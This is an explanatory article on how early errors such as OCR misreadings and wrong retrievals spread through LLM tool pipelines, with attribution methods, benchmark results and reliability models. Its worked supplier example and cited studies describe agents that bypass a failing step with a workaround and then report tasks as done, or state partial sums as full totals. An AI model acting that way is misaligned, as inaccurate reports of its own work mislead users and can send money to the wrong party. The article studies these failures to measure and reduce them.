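# How early errors spread through LLM tool pipelines, and why models often fail to trace them to their source

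## What a tool pipeline is and what it means to trace an error

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text, but by itself it cannot open a file, query a database or send money. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a name and arguments. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it reads what a tool returned and decides on the next step. A tool pipeline is a sequence of model and tool steps in which later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a short pipeline in which a search step fetches passages from a document collection and the model answers from them. Other pipelines begin with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts page images into text, and feed that text into lookups, calculations and payments.

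An early step can return a wrong result that looks fine. The later steps may all work properly and still carry the mistake forward, until it causes a failure that seems unrelated. Tracing the error means working back from that failure to the step that went wrong.

### What each step gets to see

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final message.

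Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the same loop into symbols. Let $g$ be the goal and $o_0$ the first observation, and let $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ be the reasoning, the action and the returned observation at step $i$. The trace, meaning the recorded sequence of the run up to step $t$, and the choice of the next action are then

$$\tau_{\le t} = \bigl(o_0, (r_i, a_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{t}\bigr), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}),$$

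where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Everything the agent can act on stands to the right of the bar. If an OCR tool has turned a scanned invoice into text, the text is in the trace and the scan is not. Some agents do receive images, and many could request the scan again, but they would need a reason to.

Even the text may not remain available to the model, because its context window limits how many tokens (word fragments) it can take in at once. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a smaller list of items. Bolin explains that in an early version, the model wrote a summary and the agent continued from that.

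Error reports also reach the model as text. The Model Context Protocol is a standard that links models to tools. Its documentation page *Errors* tells developers to report a recoverable failure as an ordinary result with the flag `isError: true` and a message, which it describes as "the only thing the model has to work with". If a tool's code doesn't detect a problem, it doesn't set the flag, and its output looks like any other.

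### One wrong character

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to pay a scanned invoice for €4,200 from a supplier with the code B8-114.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run OCR on the invoice | Supplier code 88-114, total €4,200 |
| 2 | Look up 88-114 in the supplier register | A different, real supplier with a yen account |
| 3 | Pay €4,200 to that account | Rejected: the account accepts only yen |
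| 4 | Send the same payment again | Rejected, with the same message |
| 5 | Convert €4,200 into yen | ¥714,000 |
| 6 | Pay ¥714,000 | Accepted |

The agent then reports that it has paid the invoice. Every call was valid, but the money has gone to a stranger. The agent never rechecked the one wrong character, an 8 where the page has a B. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a related case, in which an agent books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. Both calls succeed, but together they break a condition that the whole trip had to meet.

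The symptom is the step at which a failure becomes visible. In the supplier run, this is step 3, which has a loud error, meaning a failure that returns an explicit error message. Step 1 has a silent error, meaning a well-formed but wrong or incomplete result with no error message. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) discusses "silent" tool errors, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) makes the same distinction between loud and quiet ones. Data flows from step 1 to step 3, so step 1 is upstream of step 3, and step 3 is downstream of step 1, regardless of which problem is discovered first.

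In step 2, the register worked correctly but still returned the wrong company. Sun and colleagues give three conditions for an accurate tool output: accurate inputs, correct and sufficient context, and a tool that makes no mistake. The lookup failed only the first condition. They also set a threshold $\epsilon$ for how far an output can differ from the correct one before it harms the final result. For example, if the OCR tool had misread the supplier's fax number instead, the payment would have been fine.

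*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 article on computing in general by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes a fault (the presumed cause), an error (an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure) and a failure (a departure from correct service as the user receives it). Faint print might be the fault, the code 88-114 in the trace is the error, and the payment to the wrong company is the failure. According to the article, many errors never reach the outside of a system.

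The cause of a failure is hard to infer from its symptom. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that a failed tool call can come from a wrong argument written by the agent, an unavailable service, or a malformed response that nothing on the agent's side checked. In the supplier run, the error message is accurate but unhelpful because it refers to the currency, which is not what went wrong.

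Three more terms describe what the agent did with the bad data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses "silent ingestion" to mean accepting faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it. The agent did this when it passed 88-114 to the register. A workaround is a change that lets the failing step pass but leaves the wrong upstream value in place, like the currency conversion at step 5. Kaynar and colleagues use the word more favorably, for "valid workarounds" that reach the right result by another route, and they count these as correct. Fabrication is asserting a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In their tests, a file read returned only half of the rows, and an agent reported the sum, 32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was 48,750 dollars. By the same standard, the closing message in the supplier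 run is a fabrication, even if nothing in it was deliberately invented.

Provenance is the record of where a value came from and what was done to it. The provenance of the account number at step 6 runs back through the register entry and the code 88-114 to the OCR output and the scan. A trace contains all of these items but may not record the links between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, on this difference. They also distinguish influence from support, since a tool output can shape a decision without justifying it. How specific the links should be is a practical question. *CausalFlow* (2026) models each step as dependent on all the steps before it. This is reasonable for a model that rereads its whole prompt, but it doesn't help narrow down the source of an error. The implementation logs more specific links, such as those from a reasoning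 step to the observations it refers to.

### The root-cause step in symbols

Blaming step 1 feels natural, but the word "cause" needs a test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a counterfactual one. Write $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ failed and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that results from keeping every step before $t$, replacing step $t$ with a correct one and letting the run continue. The root-cause step is

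$$t^{*} = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0 \,\}.$$

The source of an error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. *CORRECT* (2025) and *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) use essentially this definition.

The formula needs the minimum because correcting any one of several steps could rescue the supplier run. A correct reading at step 1 would do it, as would searching the register by the supplier's name at step 2, or looking at the scan again at step 5 instead of doing the conversion. Until the money leaves, a correction at any step could still rescue the run, so steps 1 to 6 all belong to the set, and only the rule of taking the smallest picks out step 1. *FALAT* (2026) adds a related check of whether a step introduces the error or inherits it from an earlier step, as step 2 does.

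Where an error starts also depends on what counts as a step. The agent's decision to run OCR was sensible, but the output was wrong. If a step includes both a call and its result, the error starts at step 1. In *SearchAuditor*, a study of failures in web-search agents, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) never let annotators blame a tool's return message. Annotators instead blame the decision that issued the call if the call was a mistake, and otherwise the first decision that misread or misused the result. Under that rule, the error would start at step 2. Either convention is defensible, but scores under one are not directly comparable with scores under the other.

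The test is hard to apply. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that annotators have no perfect replacement step and cannot regenerate the run from it, so they have to imagine the outcome. Actual replay is difficult because agents behave randomly. Hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance, so Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the result of a replay as a distribution of outcomes. Rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also resamples the decisive later step, which makes the early one appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling the agent's decision still changes the outcome, and this step may well differ from $t^{*}$.

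Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with chance by subtracting it. They restore the exact state before step $t$, put in a replacement action $a'$ and let the same agent continue, five times over. They do the same with the agent's original action $a_t$ as a placebo. Let $S(a)$ be the share of the five continuations that succeed after action $a$. The score of the replacement is then

$$S(a') - S(a_t).$$

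If the agent would have recovered on a second try, the placebo run also recovers and the score stays near zero. A high score means that intervening at that step works, but they acknowledge that the step need not be the earliest cause. For example, rereading the scan at step 5 would score well.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* also raises a more basic objection, that changing one step at a time misses compound errors. Suppose the agent had misread the supplier code and, separately, taken the total from the wrong invoice. Correcting either mistake alone leaves a bad payment, so there may be no $t$ that satisfies the definition. In other runs, the failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either one then saves the run, so each looks fully responsible. Shah splits the blame in such cases with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all combinations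 of the other steps. The counterfactual definition works best for a single early mistake like the misread code.

### Notice, locate, repair, redo

To recover from the supplier problem on its own, an agent must notice that something is wrong, find the step where the error began, correct the value there, and redo the steps that depended on it.

The rejection at step 3 makes it easy to notice that something is wrong, though the agent notices only a currency problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentTether* that locating an error also requires knowing which earlier output each later decision used. In one of their banking tasks, an agent could not close an account because a check deposit had failed. The deposit had failed because the agent left out the amount. When it tried to repair the run, the agent mistook this for a problem with the account information and repeated the malformed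 call.

Replacing 88-114 with B8-114 fixes the error at its source, but the wrong company's register entry, its account number and the yen figure all came from the bad code and are still in the prompt. The agent also has to look up the supplier again and discard the converted amount. If step 6 has already gone through, a new lookup won't reverse it, and someone has to get the money back.

Sun and colleagues divide the task into failure detection, fault assignment and recovery planning, a similar division that doesn't treat redoing the work as a separate job. An agent can change its plan, as at step 5, without having located the error, so Kraishan measures noticing, replanning and recovery separately. An agent can also recover without visibly noticing the error. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product qualifies,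 and then picks the right one with no sign that it diagnosed the loop.

Self-correction is when a model fixes its own earlier mistake without outside help. Failure attribution means identifying which agent or step was responsible for a failed run, but not fixing the error. Benchmarks usually test it on traces of finished runs.

### Fault injection and the clean run

Natural failures rarely have a known cause. In fault injection, the experimenter introduces a known error by altering one tool result, then measures what the agent does next. For the supplier task, this would mean changing B8-114 to 88-114 in the OCR output and nothing else. Kraishan injects faults into tasks such as travel booking and trading. Each fault occurs once and later calls behave normally, so the agent always has a chance to recover. Silent faults keep the result's structure but change its content, for example by moving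 a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Kaynar and colleagues attach each fault to a particular call, and some of their faults persist when the agent retries.

The altered run needs to be compared with a clean run of the same task, because the agent might have been unable to do the task anyway. A corrupted output may also show no sign of error on its own. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) lists only one observable signal for it, which is that the output differs from the clean run. Software engineers have long compared a faulty run with a fault-free "golden run" and taken any deviation as a sign that the error has spread. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (Winter, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method can raise false alarms when a program runs several threads in parallel. For example, the same four pieces of work can enter a queue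 in a different order each time, so the runs differ even though nothing is broken.

The same problem is worse in agents. Kraishan tested six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A single altered run that ends differently from its clean partner therefore proves very little, and only rates over many pairs can show an effect. Clean runs also give the false-alarm rate. The agents reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials, partly because the test environments produce some genuine errors of their own, so a raw count of "noticed" faults overstates how well the agent detects faults.

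Experimenters also have to check that the fault had an effect. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that the fault targeted. Faults meant to truncate or distort data fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the result already had only one row.

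## How misread and wrongly retrieved documents put wrong values into a pipeline

The misread supplier code was a made-up example, but pipelines that start from scanned pages produce similar errors without an experimenter injecting them. Some errors enter when a program converts a page image into text. Others enter when a search step returns the wrong passage, or misses the right one because its text already contains mistakes.

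### From page to text

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a test of how accurately 58 models turn page images into structured text. The models range from small programs built for OCR to general models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the 1,475 pages comes from HTML code that records its contents exactly. The test includes a clean image of every page, a digitally degraded copy, and a recapture, such as a phone photograph of a printout. Scores run from 0 to 100 and average accuracy on text, formulas and tables. Across the three versions, the best model scored 79.69 and the mean over all models was 63.84. Scores averaged 3.34 points lower on the degraded copies than on the clean images, and 11.61 points lower on the recaptures.

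These scores don't translate into a rate of wrong answers, because a wrong letter in a heading can lower a score as much as a wrong digit in a price. The individual mistakes are more informative. On a clean image of a shipping document, the model GLM-OCR misread a total of $426,370 as $420,370, even though it correctly copied the amount written in words. In an event log, an extra zero turned a timeout of 30,000 milliseconds into 300,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro read revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit copy of a hotel dashboard. It read the same figure correctly on the clean image and the recapture, so a worse image isn't always read less accurately.

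A model can also read a number correctly and attach it to the wrong label. In one quotation, 40% of the price was due on delivery of the hardware and 20% on acceptance of the project, but a model's output gave 20% for delivery. The page does contain that number, so searching for it wouldn't expose the mistake.

In large tables, a misreading can affect a whole row or column. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 questions about the U.S. Treasury Bulletins, an 89,000-page archive covering nearly a century. It reports shifted and missing rows and columns, and lost subheadings and footnotes. The bulletins give some amounts in thousands of dollars and others in millions, so a table that has lost its heading could look complete and still lead to an answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

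When the agents worked from the original PDFs, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found a "40–50% failure rate attributable to parsing errors". Parsing is the conversion of a page into text and tables. The figure is probably a share of the failures rather than of all attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three models in this setting, failed on 52% of the questions, so under the other reading parsing would have caused nearly all of its failures. Giving the agents text from a parser made by Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, raised accuracy by 6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 20 for GPT-5.4. That text also had errors, so these gains probably understate how much parsing errors lowered accuracy.

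### Seventy questions about Treasury records

In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) measured how more recent agents cope with such pages. They put 1,435 scanned U.S. Treasury publications from 1793 to 2024 into a replica of the file-storage service Dropbox and wrote 70 questions, each with a single number as its answer. The files contain only images, so a Dropbox search can match their names but not their contents. An agent has to pick a volume by its name, pass a download link to Reducto's OCR service, and request particular pages, which come back as text and tables. Some agents also looked at the page images. A script accepts an answer only if it is very close to the correct value, within about a dollar for most dollar amounts.

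Ten agents, each a model run in a loop by a command-line program, tried every question three times, for 2,100 attempts in all. The table shows the percentage of each agent's attempts that succeeded, overall and by scan quality.

| Agent | All 70 questions | Clear (26) | Blurry (24) | Very blurry (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8 | 62 | 72 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0 | 55 | 74 | 50 |
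| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4 | 73 | 50 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.0 | 55 | 58 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9 | 54 | 54 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1 | 40 | 49 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.6 | 40 | 33 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27.1 | 37 | 33 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.1 | 21 | 28 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7 | 24 | 19 | 3 |

The three groups contain different questions, so the columns don't isolate the effect of blur. Five agents did better on the blurry scans than on the clear ones. But every agent did worst on the very blurry scans, and most did much worse.

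About three quarters of the 1,269 failed attempts produced a wrong number, and most of the rest produced no number. More than a quarter of the wrong numbers were off by a single digit. Tambi and colleagues had a model assign one main cause to each failure, and an independent recheck of a sample matched the model's choice in 93% of cases. Misread digits were the most common cause, at 36% of failures. These misreadings affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones, and the most common mix-up was between an 8 and a 6 or a 9.

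The 36% includes both figures misread from the scan and figures the agent misread from Reducto's text, so it doesn't separate the OCR service's mistakes from the model's. It is also probably higher than in ordinary office work, because every question depends on a table cell that the table's totals can confirm, and Tambi and colleagues acknowledge that this favors faint, hard-to-read figures. All agents used the same OCR service, and another might produce different mistakes.

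A wrong number is often worse for a pipeline than no number, because the next step will accept it. Of the top two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher score but gave wrong numbers more often. It nearly always answered, and 69% of its answers were right, so roughly 29% of all its attempts produced a wrong number. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts, but 83% of the numbers it gave were right, so roughly 12% of all its attempts produced a wrong number.

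Looking at the page image doesn't reliably resolve a doubtful digit. Agents solved 42% of the attempts in which they looked at an image and 29% of the others. Among attempts that lasted at least five minutes, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so part of the overall gap may reflect more thorough work. On very blurry scans, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked at the page in nearly all of its attempts, but more than half of the answers it gave were still misreadings.

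### A faint 8 and a missing $90,000

The answer to question P092 is the combined balance of the states' and territories' accounts in the unemployment trust fund on June 30, 1945, excluding a separate account for railroad workers. It appears in a single cell on page 668 of a 766-page volume. In the scan, the figure is 6,679,29?,407.45, where ? marks a faint digit that looks like a 6.

The digit is an 8, and other figures on the page settle the matter in three ways. The first is to subtract the withdrawals from the receipts:

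$$9{,}010{,}689{,}947.62 - 2{,}331{,}391{,}540.17 = 6{,}679{,}298{,}407.45.$$

The second is to subtract the railroad account from the grand total:

$$7{,}315{,}691{,}196.62 - 636{,}392{,}789.17 = 6{,}679{,}298{,}407.45.$$

The third is to add up the balances of the 51 states and territories, which gives the same figure again.

Only 11 of the 30 attempts gave the right answer. Another 16 gave 6,679,296,407.45, with a 6 in place of the 8. The difference is 2,000 dollars in 6.7 billion, or about 0.00003%, and a grader that allowed a 1% error would have passed every wrong number on this question. That accuracy is good enough for a chart of the trust fund's growth but not for reconciling accounts. The error was small only by luck, since the same misreading three places further to the left would have changed the total by 2 million dollars.

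In question P004, a small error changes the meaning of the answer. It asks how the appropriations for the State Department's Foreign Intercourse accounts changed from fiscal year 1923 to 1924. The agent has to go through the accounts in two volumes, decide which appropriations count, and add them up for each year. The correct sums give

$$8{,}741{,}552.24 - 8{,}768{,}393.16 = -26{,}840.92,$$

a fall of about 27,000 dollars. Half of the 30 attempts found it. Seven others arrived at 8,678,393.16 for 1923, which is exactly 90,000 dollars too low, and therefore reported

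$$8{,}741{,}552.24 - 8{,}678{,}393.16 = +63{,}159.08.$$

Because the two sums are so close, a 1% error in one became a 335% error in the difference and made a fall look like a rise.

Tambi and colleagues don't say what caused the 90,000-dollar error. The wrong sum is the right one with the 7 and the 6 swapped (8,678 instead of 8,768), so the agent may have transposed the digits. But it could also have left out or misread an appropriation. Someone who saw only the final answer couldn't tell which had happened, and would have little reason to suspect the 1923 figure.

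### Misreadings and misprints

In P092, agents misread a correct page, but sometimes the page itself is wrong. Question P050 asks for the percentage change in spending from the Census Bureau's salaries and expenses account between fiscal years 1979 and 1980. The 1979 volume prints the subtotal as 50,521,194.74 dollars. The rows above it add up to 50,531,194.75, which also equals the appropriation minus the amount withdrawn, so the subtotal is a misprint. Agents answered 9.11%, the rise calculated from the rows, in 17 of 30 attempts, and 9.13%, the rise calculated from the printed subtotal, in 8.

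An OCR program that returns 50,521,194.74 here has read the text correctly. A sharper scan or a better OCR model would help with P092 but not with P050. In both cases the surrounding figures reveal the problem, so comparing the value with its totals would catch it. Developers could also build this comparison into a pipeline as a separate step.

In seven of the 70 questions, the printed figure contradicts its table's totals. Agents succeeded in 24% of their attempts on these seven and 41% on the rest. In most of the failed attempts, the agent reported the printed figure. In 30 of them, it did so even after running a check that pointed to the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 once wrote down the correct total and then added, "My answer uses the printed figure."

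The agents had some reason to report the printed figure, because their instructions told them to ground every figure in the documents and didn't cover tables that contradict themselves. An archivist might well report the printed figure and mention the discrepancy. The script checked only the final number, so a reply that did this would also have failed. The 30 replies are therefore weak evidence that the agents couldn't judge which figure was right, and better evidence that a successful check doesn't always change the value passed to the next step. Agents also accept wrong results from other kinds of tools, but in these replies they had already found the evidence against the number.

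### Why the same mistake can win a vote

A common way to make a model more reliable is to run it several times and take the most frequent answer. This works if the wrong answers differ from one another, so that the correct answer is the most frequent. In P092, the misread figure would win the vote by 16 to 11.

Tambi and colleagues found that 62% of the wrong numbers were also given by at least one other agent. Each agent tended to solve a question in all three attempts or in none, and in 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number every time. The most common answer was wrong on 20 of the 70 questions, so a majority vote over all the attempts could solve at most 50, although 68 had at least one correct attempt.

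Fifty out of 70 is 71%, slightly above the best agent's 64.8%, so voting can help a little. But 71% is an upper limit, and reaching it takes 30 runs per question. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also saw modest but consistent gains from voting on their own questions, with less improvement for stronger models. The gains are probably small because the attempts aren't independent. They all start from the same faint ink and, in the later benchmark, the same OCR service. Another run gives the model another chance to reason correctly, but no new information about the digit.

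These shared mistakes were also hard to predict. While writing the questions, Tambi and colleagues listed 303 plausible wrong answers, such as a misread cell or the figure from a neighboring year. The agents gave only 20 of them. Of the 38 wrong numbers that four or more agents agreed on, 29 weren't on the list, so a pipeline that screened for mistakes predicted in advance would have missed most of them.

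### Correct characters, wrong contract

OCR can copy every character correctly and still lose the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 for each day of delay. Earlier terms of 90 days and $5,000 are still on the page, but crossed out. The OCR output keeps all the words but drops the strikethroughs, so the deadline becomes "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and the penalty "$5,000 $2,000 per day".

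The model that received this text couldn't determine which terms applied, and it attributed the confusion to "drafting errors" in the contract. The problem was real, but the conversion step had caused it. The model had little evidence of this, because nothing in the text showed that some of the words had been crossed out.

This contract illustrates a wider result from InduOCRBench, Sun and colleagues' test set of 570 documents, most of them from business workflows. They ran ten OCR systems on the documents, passed each output through the same RAG pipeline, and had GPT-5 answer questions from the retrieved passages. On documents in which underlining, color or other styling carries meaning, OCR accuracy was 82.9%, but only 52.8% of the answers were correct. On documents that merely use different fonts, the two figures were 97.2% and 97.5%.

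The 30-point gap needs careful interpretation because the two percentages measure different things. Sun and colleagues also wrote the questions about styled documents by hand, with references to underlined text or red annotations, while a model generated the questions for most other document types. The handwritten questions therefore tested exactly the information that OCR tends to discard, and results might be better on typical questions about the same documents. Still, someone who monitors only character accuracy would see a respectable 83% and have no warning that this information was missing.

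Answers can also be more accurate than the OCR text they are based on. On pages with watermarks, OCR accuracy was 80.5% and answer accuracy was 90.2%, and pages with busy backgrounds showed a similar gap. When noise damages single characters, the model can often work them out from the rest of the sentence. This helps much less with a supplier code or an account balance than with a misspelled word, because any digit is as plausible as another.

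### Passages that the search misses

In a RAG pipeline that searches short passages cut from OCR output, damaged text can cause errors in retrieval or in generation. Suppose the supplier's contract is in the document collection, but OCR has again turned B8-114 into 88-114. A keyword search for B8-114 will not match that code and may return a different contract. The model then answers from the wrong contract without receiving the misread code. This is a retrieval-side loss. A generation-side loss occurs when the search finds the right passage, but the passage no longer contains the correct answer.

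To tell the two apart, Sun and colleagues compared the output of one OCR system, PaddleOCR-VL, with a perfect transcription of the same documents. They measured recall, which is how far the retrieved passages contain the evidence for the right answer, and the accuracy of the answers themselves:

$$\Delta\text{Recall} = \text{Recall}_{\text{OCR}} - \text{Recall}_{\text{perfect}}, \qquad \Delta\text{Acc} = \text{Acc}_{\text{OCR}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{perfect}}.$$

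| Type of document | Change in recall (points) | Change in answer accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very long or very wide pages | about −22 | −20 to −22 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables that run across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Meaningful styling | −10.6 | −41.2 |

On very long and very wide pages, such as receipts and project charts, recall and accuracy fall by about the same amount, so the missing passages could explain all of the lost answers. With meaningful styling, accuracy falls four times as far as recall. The search still finds most of the passages, but the model can't use what it gets. Columns and tables across pages cause both problems. These comparisons are rough because they don't show whether the questions with missing passages are the same ones the model stopped answering correctly.

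Sun and colleagues also tried other search methods and another way of splitting the text, but the pattern barely changed. They then gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of text. Accuracy on styled documents rose from 40.3% to 51.6%, since the lines and colors were visible again. But average accuracy across all types fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. As with the blurry Treasury scans, access to the original page doesn't guarantee a better reading. Images also don't help when the search misses the right page.

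An earlier benchmark, OHRBench, found losses at both points with older and smaller models. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 8,561 page images from textbooks, laws, newspapers and other sources, along with 8,498 questions. They tested the search alone, the answering model alone when given the right page, and the whole pipeline. The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B as answering models. With the best OCR system, the search score fell from 70.0 to 59.2, the answering score from 43.9 to 37.5, and the whole pipeline's score from 36.1 to 31.1, a relative loss of 14%.

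In OHRBench, Zhang and colleagues distinguish semantic noise, meaning misrecognized content, from formatting noise, such as stray bold markers or a table in a different markup language. Severe semantic noise cut the performance of most search methods and models nearly in half. It hurt both search methods, one of which matches words while the other compares meanings. Formatting noise did little harm to questions about plain text and mainly affected those about tables, formulas and charts. Extra markup around a word is harmless, unlike the missing strikethrough in the contract example.

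OCR programs can also put text in the wrong order. If a paragraph breaks off at the bottom of one column and continues at the top of the next, the program has to join the two halves. On OHRBench questions that depend on this, the whole pipeline scored 18.7 with a perfect transcription. It scored 17.8 with MinerU, which orders text blocks by fixed rules, but only 8.8 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision model that was the best OCR system overall. The hardest cases in InduOCRBench are old books with vertical text and traditional characters. OCR scores on these ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 87.1% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

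Character-level scores are a poor guide to these losses. In OHRBench, MinerU's output was closer to the true text than that of another system, Marker, with an average edit distance of 0.24 against 0.28 (lower is better). But the search score was 50.1 with MinerU's text and 56.6 with Marker's.

### The right table in the wrong edition

Retrieval can also supply a wrong value even when the text is read correctly. The Treasury often publishes a preliminary figure and revises it in a later bulletin, so the same statistic for the same month can appear with different values. For example, the December 2013 issue revised figures for March, May and June that the September issue had printed. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that agents often settled on the first plausible value, even when the instructions explicitly asked for the most recent one.

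An outdated figure is harder to catch than a misread digit. It matches the official document it was copied from, and it may agree with all the totals on its page, because those are outdated too. The agent can find the error only by checking the later bulletin, and to do that it has to suspect that such a bulletin exists.

Finding the right pages is a good part of the difficulty in this archive. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave the agents the PDF pages they needed, accuracy rose by 13 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 19 for GPT-5.4 and 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Pushing the agents to check for revisions on their own often backfired. They kept searching until the results filled their context windows, lost track of figures they had already confirmed, and resorted to approximations when they reached the step limit.

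## How an early error affects the steps that follow

The simplest estimate of how mistakes add up in a pipeline multiplies the reliabilities of its steps. If each of $n$ steps works with probability $p$, all of them work with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{n}.$$

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, five steps all succeed 59% of the time, and twenty steps 12% of the time. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses this calculation to explain why agents with tools did badly at querying a code-analysis program. With an example rate of 90% per call, four calls all succeed about 66% of the time. The agents in that experiment, built on Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, matched the correct output in 15% to 25% of trials. Either their steps were much less reliable than 90%, or compounding was not the main problem.

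Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around and ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the length rises to about 693 steps, so two models that look almost equally good on single steps can differ tenfold in the length of task they can handle. This illustration, from Sinha and colleagues, assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. Their own experiments contradict the first assumption.

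### What the estimate assumes

Suppose each of five steps is right in 90% of runs. If the steps fail independently, all five are right in 59% of runs. If they don't, the share could be anywhere from 50%, when no run contains more than one mistake, to 90%, when all the mistakes fall in the same tenth of runs, perhaps those that start from an unreadable scan. Steps in a real pipeline often fail for the same reason. For example, the agents working with the Treasury records all misread the same faint 8. When mistakes cluster like this, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimates the pipeline's reliability.

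There is a version of the formula that doesn't need independence:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right}).$$

The reliability used in the product should be that of a step with no errors before it. An average over all recorded steps also includes steps in runs that had already gone wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a step is roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. If a step after a correct one fails 2% of the time, a step after a wrong one would fail 22% to 28% of the time. Some of this difference may reflect hard tasks, on which every step is more likely to fail.

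The estimate also assumes that every step is essential, so it would count even the harmless misreading of a fax number as a failure. And it assumes that nothing corrects a mistake, which matters most in long runs.

### Adding correction

A chain with two states, clean and wrong, is enough to show the effect of correction. At each step, a clean state turns wrong with probability $e$, and a wrong state returns to clean with probability $c$. Let $w_t$ be the chance of being wrong after $t$ steps, starting clean. Then

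$$w_{t+1} = (1-c)\,w_t + e\,(1-w_t), \qquad w_0 = 0,$$

and solving this gives

$$w_n = \frac{e}{e+c}\,\bigl(1-(1-e-c)^n\bigr).$$

Without correction, this reduces to $1-(1-e)^n$, the old estimate with $p = 1-e$. If errors can be corrected, the risk levels off at $e/(e+c)$ as the run gets longer.

The same chain shows how long an early error matters. Starting a run in the wrong state instead of the clean one raises its chance of being wrong after $n$ steps by exactly $(1-e-c)^n$. The table uses an error rate of $e = 0.05$.

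| Correction rate $c$ | Chance of being wrong after 20 steps | Level in a very long run | Added risk after 20 steps if the run starts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% | 36 points |
| 0.02 | 55% | 71% | 23 points |
| 0.3 | 14% | 14% | 0.02 points |

A correction rate of 2% barely helps over 20 steps. At 30%, the run has practically forgotten how it started.

These numbers are invented for illustration, and the chain leaves out a lot. It treats all errors as equally bad and equally easy to correct, whether they are one step old or fifteen. It also treats correction as a single event, but an agent that fixes a value still has to redo the steps that used it.

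The most serious omission is damage that no correction can undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an action can turn a false assumption into a change in an external system that no checkpoint reverses. Suppose each step taken in a wrong state has a 5% chance of doing this, for example by sending a payment. Even with $c = 0.3$, about 10% of runs have done permanent damage after 20 steps, and 46% after 100. The risk no longer levels off, because each new mistake can do harm before the agent corrects it.

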